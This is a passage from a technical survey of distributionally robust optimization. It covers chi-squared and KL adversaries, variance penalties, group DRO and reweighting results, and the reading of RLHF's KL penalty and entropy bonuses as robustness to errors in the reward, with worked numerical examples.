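| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.50 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 1, 3 | 2.00 | 0, 0.28, 0.28, 3.44 | 1.86 |
| 3 | −1.45, 1, 1, 3.45 | 2.22 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.00 |

At $\rho=0.5$ the adversary has already removed the zero-loss example. For larger $\rho$, the formula requires a negative weight on that example, which no distribution can have. At $\rho=3$ all the weight is on the example with the highest loss, so the adversary can't raise the loss any further.

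Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the condition for an exact match, which in this notation is $\rho\le\mathrm{Var}/(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2$. They prove that for larger $\rho$ the formula overstates the worst case by at most $\rho$ times the range of the loss. If the radius shrinks like $1/n$, this gap shrinks faster than the penalty does, as was also true of the gradient penalty's error.

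### A radius for sampling error

Why would anyone let the radius shrink like $1/n$? Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, give a statistical reason. They set the radius to $c/n$ and take $c$ from a table of the chi-squared distribution. For a one-sided 95% guarantee, $c$ is 2.71. With 1,000 examples and losses that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is then

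$$\sqrt{2.71/1000}\times0.5\approx0.026,$$

which is 1.645 standard errors of the mean, as in an ordinary confidence interval. If a single model is best for the true distribution, the minimum of the robust objective is an upper confidence bound on that model's expected loss, and its coverage approaches 95% as the dataset grows. The same guarantee holds for KL and other smooth divergences, once one rescales the radius to match the divergence's curvature.

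This adversary represents bad luck in drawing the sample. With enough data it disappears, and the robust model approaches the ordinary one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) use the same formula but keep the radius fixed however much data there is. They want protection against a real difference between the training population and the one the model is later used on, and more data does not remove that risk.

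### Why not just penalize the variance?

One could minimize $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$ directly, without an adversary. Duchi and Namkoong object that this is hard because the standard deviation need not be convex in the model's parameters, even when the loss is. In their example, a model guesses a number $\theta$, the truth is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the loss is the distance between them. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.748 at $\theta=0$, falls to 0.707 at $\theta=0.25$, then rises to 1.414 and stays there for guesses beyond 2. A method that follows the slope can get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum of such a function. The robust objective has no such points when the loss is convex, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

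The variance penalty also counts unusually low losses against a model. Suppose a model has losses 1, 1, 1 and 2, and a change in its parameters lowers the first loss to 0. At $\rho=2$, the variance formula rises from 1.862 to 2.000, so someone minimizing it would reject the change, even though the true worst case falls slightly, from 1.862 to 1.860.

The negative weights in the table explain the difference. A small change in one loss changes the formula by $r_i/n$ times as much, so where $r_i$ is negative, the formula's value falls as the loss rises. This can't happen with the robust objective, because the adversary's weights are nonnegative. The robust objective therefore penalizes only the high-loss side of the spread, at least at radii large enough for it to differ from the formula.

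### Exponential weights from a KL price

Now let the adversary choose any distribution $P$ over the training examples, at a price of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence from the empirical distribution $\hat P$. Define $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, and let $P^*$ be the distribution with weights $r_i^*=e^{\ell_i/\tau}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $\ell_i=\tau\log r_i^*+\tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives

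$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $P$, and it is largest, at zero, when $P=P^*$. So

$$\max_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big\}=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big].$$

Reweighting by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ is known as exponential tilting. For losses of 0, 1, 1 and 2 with $\tau=1$, the weights are 0.29, 0.79, 0.79 and 2.14. They raise the average loss to 1.462, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.222 leaves 1.240. If $\tau$ is large, the result is close to $\bar\ell+\mathrm{Var}/(2\tau)$, which would be 1.25 here. As in the two-response example, limiting the divergence to a fixed radius leads to a square root (the standard deviation), while penalizing the divergence leads to the square itself (the variance).

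An adversary with a fixed KL radius also uses exponential weights, but $\tau$ must then be set so that the KL divergence equals the radius. For these losses and a radius of 0.222, $\tau$ is 1 and the worst case is 1.462. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, study the reverse problem, in which a learner spreads probability over many models to minimize loss, with a penalty for diverging from a reference distribution. Models with low loss therefore gain weight, just as responses with high reward do in RLHF. They prove that the penalized and constrained versions share a unique solution if the allowed radius equals the divergence of the penalized solution. The only exception that matters in practice is when every model has the same loss, because any distribution within the radius then solves the constrained problem.

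The log-exponential formula also appears in KL-robust DPO, where the losses are on preference pairs, and in reward modeling, where uncertain rewards replace the losses.

Exponential weights are very sensitive to outliers. If a fifth example has a loss of 10, perhaps because someone mislabeled it, it receives 99.9% of the total weight at $\tau=1$, and training nearly ignores the other four. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of DRO in general and cites a variant called DORO that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. If those examples are a rare but real group rather than mistakes, DORO discards the cases that robustness was supposed to protect.

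### With 0-1 loss, the ranking does not change

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An adversary that looks only at this loss sees two sorts of example. It gives all the errors one weight and all the correct answers a lower one, so the robust risk depends on nothing but the error rate. For a χ² ball and an error rate $e$, the earlier formula gives

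$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}\qquad\text{for } e\le\frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

and the robust risk is 1 for any higher error rate. With $\rho=1$, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 10% have robust risks of about 27% and 40%. The numbers are worse but their order is the same.

Hu and colleagues prove this for every divergence of the same family, including KL. A classifier with robust risk below 1 has lower robust risk than another exactly when it has lower ordinary risk. Classifiers with different ordinary risks can tie at a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can then put all its weight on errors. So a developer who uses robust error to choose among classifiers, or to tune a setting such as regularizer strength, will pick the one with the lowest ordinary error. The 27% figure is still a valid bound on the error after any reweighting within the ball.

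The same thing happens with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that with 0-1 loss, CVaR equals the error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. The paper also suggests avoiding this by randomizing. Suppose two classifiers each fail on a different 10% of the examples, with no overlap, so each has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$. Choosing between them by a coin flip for each prediction gives a failure probability of one half on 20% of the examples, so the CVaR falls to 0.5 while the average error stays at 10%.

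### Steeper losses

Neural networks are usually trained on a surrogate such as the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, because the gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero almost everywhere. Unlike the 0-1 loss, the surrogate takes many values, so the adversary can give a bad error more weight than a slight one. The argument for 0-1 loss therefore no longer applies, and robust training might produce a different classifier from ordinary training.

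The KL adversary with $\tau=1$ gives a neat test case. The exponential of the logistic loss is $1+e^{-m}$, so the robust objective is

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[1+e^{-m}\big].$$

Minimizing this objective is the same as minimizing the average of $e^{-m}$, so robust training with the original standard loss is equivalent to ordinary training with AdaBoost's exponential loss.

Suppose that 70% of the examples with some input $x$ are positive, and that the model's score at $x$ can take any value. The logistic loss gives a score of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. The exponential loss gives half that score, 0.42, which would correspond to about 60%. The robust model is less confident, but it still predicts the positive class. It never switches to the minority label because positive and negative examples have equal losses at a score of zero, so the adversary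 weights them equally there, and the score still moves toward the majority label.

Hu and colleagues generalize both halves of this example. One loss is steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope times a nonnegative factor that never falls, and somewhere rises, as the other loss rises. The exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss in this sense, with factor $1+e^{-m}$. They prove that any stationary point of the robust problem (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. This covers any model with a single real-valued output, including deep networks. The proof works because the adversary's weight on each example depends only on that example's loss, so the weights can be built into the loss function.

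Their other theorem covers the usual surrogate losses, including logistic, hinge and cross-entropy. If the model can represent any function and the learner knows the true training distribution, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the *training* distribution.

How much this matters in practice depends on the model. The Bayes result assumes unlimited flexibility and unlimited data. A linear classifier trained on finite data meets neither condition, and a steeper loss can move its boundary by giving more weight to errors far from it. Hu and colleagues expect this to do more harm than good, since outliers get the most weight. Duchi and Namkoong are more optimistic. In their classification experiments, the robust method improved accuracy on rare classes and reduced it only slightly on common ones. In regression,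 where the same loss is usually used for training and testing, Hu and colleagues agree that robust training can work as intended, provided the data contain no serious outliers.

### Restricting the adversary to groups

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to give the adversary less freedom. The user sorts the training examples into categories, such as classes, subclasses or places of collection, and assumes that only the categories' shares will change. The adversary must then use a single weight for every example in a category. For a small χ² radius, the robust risk becomes

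$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall risk, $p_z$ the share of category $z$, and $R_z$ the risk within it. The penalty now falls on differences between categories rather than between examples, and the ranking of classifiers can change.

Suppose that 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. Classifier A makes no errors on the large group and is wrong half the time on the small one, so its overall error rate is 5%. Classifier B has an error rate of 10% on both. At $\rho=1$, the unrestricted adversary can raise A's error rate to 27% and B's to 40%, so A is the better choice. The restricted adversary can raise the small group's share from 10% to 40%. This raises A's error rate to 20% but leaves B's at 10%, so B is the better choice.

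Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on eight datasets, using linear models with cross-entropy loss and a KL radius of 0.5. In four of the comparisons with classes as the categories, the error rates in percent were:

| Dataset | Average error: ordinary | Unrestricted | Grouped | Worst-case error over class shares: ordinary | Unrestricted | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
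| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

They ran twelve comparisons, eight with classes as the categories and four with subclasses. Training against the unrestricted adversary raised the average error in all twelve and lowered the worst-case error over category shares in only two. Grouped training lowered that worst-case error in eleven.

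On the Letter dataset with subclasses, grouped training lowered the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but nearly doubled the average error, from 17.5% to 34.2%. The tests used the same categories and radius as the training, so they provide little evidence about shifts the user failed to anticipate.

### Models that fit every example

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples and can drive the loss on every training example to zero. The losses then have no variance, so the variance penalty is zero, and an adversary that can only reweight the data cannot increase the training loss. The same is true if the adversary reweights groups of examples, because every group's training loss is also zero.

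This leaves open which of the many perfectly fitting models training will reach. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that under certain conditions reweighting does not change that either. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.) They define generalized reweighting as any method that updates the model at each step to reduce a weighted loss over the training examples, with weights that may change during training. The definition includes fixed weights that balance the groups, the χ² and CVaR adversaries, and group DRO, which multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its current loss after every step.

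The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the proportions in that combination but can't add a new direction. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: input $(1,0,0)$ with label 3, and input $(0,1,0)$ with label 5. The parameters $(3,5,c)$ fit both examples perfectly for any $c$, but no weighting moves the third parameter, so training always ends at $(3,5,0)$. Putting ten times the weight on the second example only makes the second parameter reach 5 sooner.

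In general, if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, the final model depends on the starting point and the training examples but not on the example weights. Zhai and colleagues show that the loss does go to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. The positive limit matters because an example whose weight falls to zero is effectively dropped from the dataset.

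They extend the result in several directions:

- For very wide neural networks with squared loss, reweighted and ordinary training give nearly the same output at every test point, and the difference shrinks to zero as the width grows.
- For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow forever, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest minimum margin, whatever the weights.
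- Adding a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters does not help if the penalty is small. With squared loss, if the wide network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalized ordinary training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$.

Their experiment used only six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, balanced weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, and did so again with a penalty weight of 0.1. With a penalty weight of 10, the three models differed, but none still fit the training data.

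The classification result for neural networks is weaker than the rest. It requires a regularizer, and it guarantees agreement only at test points where a certain reference classifier is confident enough. The required confidence is proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the training loss, so cutting the loss from 0.01 to one millionth lowers it by only about 45%. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their wide networks behave almost like linear models, that real networks may not, and that the theorems assume training without early stopping.

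### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on image classifiers fits the theory fairly well. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With balanced weights, it was learning all the distinctions together by about step 70. In a simplified model, they prove that the weights change the speed of learning but not its end point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) likewise reports that, on photographs of cats and dogs, the share of images classified as dogs followed the weights early in training, but the differences disappeared over many epochs.

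Grouping the data does not reliably solve this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a large network can memorize its few minority examples and still rely on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, for everything else. Group DRO can then end up about as biased as ordinary training. The same study notes reports of large gains on unseen data when the true group labels are available, so this does not always happen.

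Weights keep their effect when the model cannot fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a common shortcut in which developers retrain only the last layer of a large network. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the data and $\kappa$ the number of retrained parameters divided by the number of examples. For Gaussian data and squared loss, they find that the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

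$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\Big)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}.$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the right weight is 7. With two parameters for every five examples, no finite weight is enough. Weights can therefore still work between the classical case, where they work as intended, and the case that Zhai and colleagues describe, but they have to be larger than the usual rule gives.

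Large language models in pretraining are far from fitting every token, and here weights clearly matter. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven-eighths of them general knowledge and one-eighth mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, with the data unchanged, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 31.4 to 32.3. These results don't contradict the theorems, which can't be applied to pretraining because their conditions fail there.

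It is much less clear that the weights should follow the adversary. Several results favor high-loss data:

- *DoReMi* (2023) used group DRO on a small model to choose the mixture of sources for a model 30 times larger, and reported 2.6 times faster training.
- *DataFlex* (2026) summarizes work by Sow and colleagues in which larger weights on higher-loss examples improved pretraining.
- Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them and shifted weight toward groups with high loss. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% in relative terms, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

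These gains are mostly in speed or overall accuracy, though, not in the worst group's results, and they could come from a better curriculum. *Aioli* (2024) also found that no existing method for choosing data mixtures consistently beat simple stratified sampling.

Li and colleagues' automatic rule, by contrast, makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its loss, so the domains with the lowest loss count most. In the 30-billion-token experiment, it gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of general knowledge, which implies that the mathematics loss was roughly a fifth as large. A robust adversary would have favored general knowledge. Over a longer run that also included code, the rule improved scores on all five benchmarks, with a gain of 17 points on GSM8K.

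The motivation for the rule is a model in which some training labels are wrong. The more labels are wrong, the higher the loss and the noisier the gradients, so a high-loss domain should get less weight. Language data are more complicated than this, but the model shows that the two approaches differ in what they assume about the cause of high loss. A robust adversary gives high-loss data more weight whether the examples are hard or their labels are wrong, but there is more to learn only if the examples are hard.

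## Uncertain rewards and dynamics: entropy, KL and norm penalties on a policy

In reinforcement learning, an adversary can change the rewards for a policy's actions or how the environment responds to them. When it changes the rewards, the robust objective often equals the ordinary one minus a KL, entropy or norm penalty on the policy. The penalty for changes in the environment's responses also depends on the policy's expected future rewards, so no fixed regularizer can reproduce it.

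### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Let $\hat r(y)$ be the proxy reward for response $y$ and $r(y)$ the true reward. The proxy's error $\Delta(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ is positive when the proxy overrates the response. An adversary who picks $\Delta$ therefore picks the true reward.

The derivation repeats the step that gave exponential weights on data. For any error function $\Delta$, define a policy $\pi_\Delta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and averaging over responses from $\pi$ gives

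$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\Delta).$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi_\Delta=\pi$. So the KL penalty is the largest value that the left side can take:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

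This is the conjugate formula for the KL penalty, and the log-exponential term is the convex conjugate. Subtracting both sides from the expected proxy reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_\Delta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary lowers the rewards by $\Delta$ and pays a price for doing so. But adding the same constant to $\Delta$ for every response lowers the first term and raises the second by equal amounts. The adversary can therefore shift any $\Delta$ until the price is zero without losing anything, which turns the price into a limit:

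$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{\Delta:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]\le1}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-\Delta].$$

The worst-case reward error is $\Delta^*(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is positive for responses the policy gives more often than the reference does and negative for those it gives less often. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the worst-case expected reward over $\pi$, so it produces a max-min policy.

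*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the same set and the same worst error. The paper writes the penalty weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in its plots means a weak penalty. Its conjugate differs slightly, $\beta(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]-1)$, because the paper allows policies whose probabilities do not sum to 1, but the conjugate is zero for exactly the same errors.

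A fixed penalty coefficient usually implies an uncertainty set whose radius changes with the policy, but the KL penalty, and so $\beta$ in RLHF, is an exception. $\beta$ and the reference policy determine the set of reward errors available to the adversary before training starts. Derman and colleagues recover the same penalty from a policy-dependent set, which allows an error of at most $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ on each response. The fixed set contains every error in this set and many others, but both have the same worst case and so lead to the same objective. Derman and colleagues think the larger set could make policies too cautious when a solver is only approximate.

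### Two responses at β = 1

Suppose the proxy rewards are $(1,0)$, the reference policy gives each response probability $1/2$, and $\beta=1$. The best policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, so it gives the first response probability $e/(e+1)$, about 73%.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence | Worst-case true rewards | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.500 | 0 | (1.000, 0.000) | 0.500 |
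| About 73/27 | 0.731 | 0.111 | (0.620, 0.620) | 0.620 |
| 90/10 | 0.900 | 0.368 | (0.412, 1.609) | 0.532 |

Against the 73/27 policy, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620. It has to raise the second because the limit requires the exponentials of the two errors, 1.462 and 0.538, to average at most 1, so overrating one response requires underrating the other. Raising the second reward helps the policy little because the policy gives that response only 27% of the time.

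Both true rewards end up at 0.62, which is also the penalized value. Changing the policy then can't raise its reward, since every mixture of the two responses earns 0.62. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition and credit Ortega and Lee with the one-step version. The KL penalty therefore makes the policy robust to a rather extreme possibility, in which every difference between the proxy rewards is an error and the responses are equally good.

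Indifference holds only at the optimum, and with some other penalties it fails even there. With proxy rewards of $(1.1,\,0.8)$, a uniform reference and a penalty of 0.05 times the χ² divergence, Brekelmans and colleagues find that the best policy always gives the first response. The worst-case rewards are then $(1.05,\,0.95)$, which are still unequal. If rewards are finite, a KL penalty never reduces the probability of a response to zero when the reference gives that response.

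### Which reward errors the penalty covers

The KL penalty covers the errors that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big]\le1$$

for each prompt. If they do, every policy earns at least its penalized value in true reward. If they do not, and the expectation is finite, then at least one policy, $\pi_\Delta$, earns less. A particular policy can still be lucky. If the proxy overrates both responses in the example by 0.1, the error is outside the set, but the 73/27 policy earns 0.631, which is above 0.620.

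The condition is stricter than it looks. The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality it implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta(y)]\le0.$$

The proxy must not overrate the reference's responses on average. An unbiased proxy is in the set only if it makes no mistakes on those responses, because equality in Jensen's inequality requires the error to be the same for every response. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean must be at most $-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the proxy would have to underrate the reference's responses by at least 1.25 on average.

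For a rare response, however, the set allows a very large error. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference gives some response once in a million samples, a proxy that underrates every other response by 0.01 may overrate that one by as much as 1.15. This suits a learned reward, which is least reliable on unfamiliar responses. If the reference never gives a response, the set puts no limit on its error, and any policy that gives it has an infinite KL penalty.

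Raising $\beta$ enlarges the set but lowers the value that the penalty guarantees. In the two-response example:

| β | Best policy | Worst errors | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995/0.005 | 0.069, −0.931 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 73/27 | 0.380, −0.620 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 52/48 | 0.488, −0.512 | 0.512 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the covered errors are those that don't overrate any response. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the condition approaches the requirement that the average error be at most zero. The plots in Brekelmans and colleagues show the same change. With a weak penalty, the covered rewards for two actions form a region with an almost square corner. With a strong penalty, the edge of the region is nearly a straight line, whose slope depends only on the reference probabilities.

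### A bound for any error

In RLHF, the average error has no clear meaning, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the choices a reward model predicts. It is useful instead to measure how far a given error lies outside the set.

Let $c=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$. Subtracting $c$ from the error on every response produces an error that the penalty does cover, and the true value falls short of the guarantee by at most $c$. So for any $\Delta$,

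$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

For the 73/27 policy, this gives:

| True rewards | Average error under the reference | Average of $e^{\Delta}$ | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) | −0.10 | 0.978 | 0.642 | 0.646 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 1.045 | 0.576 | 0.592 |
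| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.15 | 1.234 | 0.410 | 0.419 |

Only the first row is inside the set. In the second row, the proxy is right on average, but the true value is below the guarantee of 0.620.

The last term of the bound doesn't depend on the policy, so training with a KL penalty maximizes this lower bound whatever the errors are, even though its value is unknown. With heavy-tailed errors, the expectation can be infinite, and the bound is then useless.

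One can remove the arbitrary constant by comparing the trained policy with the reference. If the proxy rewards and the errors are both normally distributed under the reference, the bound guarantees the best policy an improvement in true reward of at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)-\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{2\beta}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 for the proxy and 0.5 for the error, and $\beta=0.5$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.75. If the errors are also independent of the true rewards, the actual improvement is 1.5. The guaranteed improvement is smaller because it is calculated for an adversary that places errors where the policy will exploit them. The guarantee disappears if the errors vary more than the proxy rewards do.

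### Tasks with many steps

A longer task can be modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the policy chooses an action $a$ in each state $s$, receives a reward, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the limit on the adversary applies separately in each state, as an average over the reference's actions there. At the optimum, the worst error on an action equals its advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's penalized value.

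They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the cell to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water. With a weak penalty, the changes are small, and the agent nearly always takes the direct route.

A more general theorem comes from Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. It covers any objective that is concave in how often the policy visits each state and action. This includes imitation learning, where the objective is to stay close to an expert's behavior and there may be no reward to begin with. For an ordinary reward with a convex penalty $\beta\,\Omega$ (they write the weight as $\varepsilon$), the best penalized value equals

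$$\min_{r'}\Big\{\max_\pi V_\pi(r')+\beta\,\Omega^*\Big(\frac{\hat r-r'}{\beta}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $V_\pi(r')$ is the policy's expected discounted reward under $r'$. The adversary now moves first and the policy responds, but a minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant.

Husain and colleagues conclude that the regularized policy is also optimal, without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. They find this striking because it shows that a policy trained on a modified objective still maximizes some ordinary reward. With a KL penalty, however, this tells us little, because every policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. In the two-response example, both responses have the same worst-case reward. Over many steps, the worst-case reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for some function $V$ of the state. Summing these rewards along a path cancels everything except the value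 of the starting state, so every policy earns the same total. The regularized policy differs from the others in having the best worst case, which is the max-min property.

### Does entropy protect against the training reward?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds $\beta H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi]$ is the entropy of the policy. It rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. With $n$ possible actions,

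$$H(\pi)=\log n-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward uniformly random actions produce the same policy. Yet two papers reach opposite conclusions about its robustness.

Eysenbach and Levine prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that entropy-trained policies are robust to some changes in reward. But they state that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". They were also surprised to find that a stronger entropy bonus shrinks the set of covered rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that the last two conclusions are wrong.

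The source of the conflict is a missing reference distribution. Eysenbach and Levine use the limit

$$\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le1,$$

which is a sum over actions where the KL version has an average. With two or more actions, every $\Delta(y)$ must then be negative, so the true reward has to be higher than the training reward for every action. If the training reward is exactly right, every $\Delta$ is zero and the sum is $n$, which breaks the limit.

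In the two-response example, the entropy version covers fewer rewards because it guarantees a higher value for each of them. At the 73/27 policy, the entropy objective is 1.313, which is the KL-penalized value of 0.620 plus $\log2$. No policy can earn 1.313 when the true rewards are $(1,0)$, so the set of rewards for which 1.313 is guaranteed excludes them. Raising $\beta$ to 2 increases the entropy objective to 1.948 but reduces the KL-penalized value to 0.562.

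Replacing entropy with a divergence subtracts $\beta\log n$ from the objective. This lowers the guarantee to a level that the training reward can meet, without changing the gradient or the best policy. The set of rewards then includes the training reward and grows with $\beta$. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem allows a similar fix, because it gives the adversary a budget $\epsilon$ for the logarithm of the sum. At $\beta=1$ and for a single decision, the worst case is the entropy objective minus $\epsilon$, so setting $\epsilon=\log n$ recovers the KL result.

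So Brekelmans and colleagues give the more useful answer, though both sets of formulas correctly identify which rewards meet their own guarantees. An entropy bonus uses uniformly random behavior as its reference, so it assumes a condition on the proxy's average error over random actions, which in a language model would be mostly meaningless strings of text. A KL penalty toward a trained reference model applies the condition to text that the reference model would plausibly write, where evidence about the proxy is easier to collect.

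### How entropy-trained policies behave in tests

Eysenbach and Levine tested entropy training mainly on simulated robots. In one task, an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure then looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. For small displacements, ordinary and entropy-trained policies both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the entropy-trained policy solved the task, and at larger displacements neither policy did.

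The likely reason is that the entropy-trained policy used many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. In another task, an arm pushed a puck to a goal. When an obstacle was placed in the way after training, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, but the entropy-trained policy often went around. The puck was also moved partway through an episode. Policies with different entropy weights all did well when the puck was undisturbed, but only the one with the largest weight withstood large displacements.

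Training a policy with entropy has a different effect from adding random noise to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the entropy-trained policy moved precisely at first and varied its route only later, where variation lost little reward. The ordinary policy with noise could get around a new obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized areas.

These tests mostly changed the environment, not the reward, and the theory for such changes is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and it applies to a policy trained on a pessimistic reward that includes the logarithm of the original reward and the entropy of the next state. The experiments appear to have used the tasks' ordinary rewards. The bound also covers a strange set of environments. In their worked example, the next state is normally distributed, and an adversary who shifts its mean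 without also increasing its variance incurs an infinite penalty, so a plain displacement, like that of the peg's hole, is hard to fit into the set.

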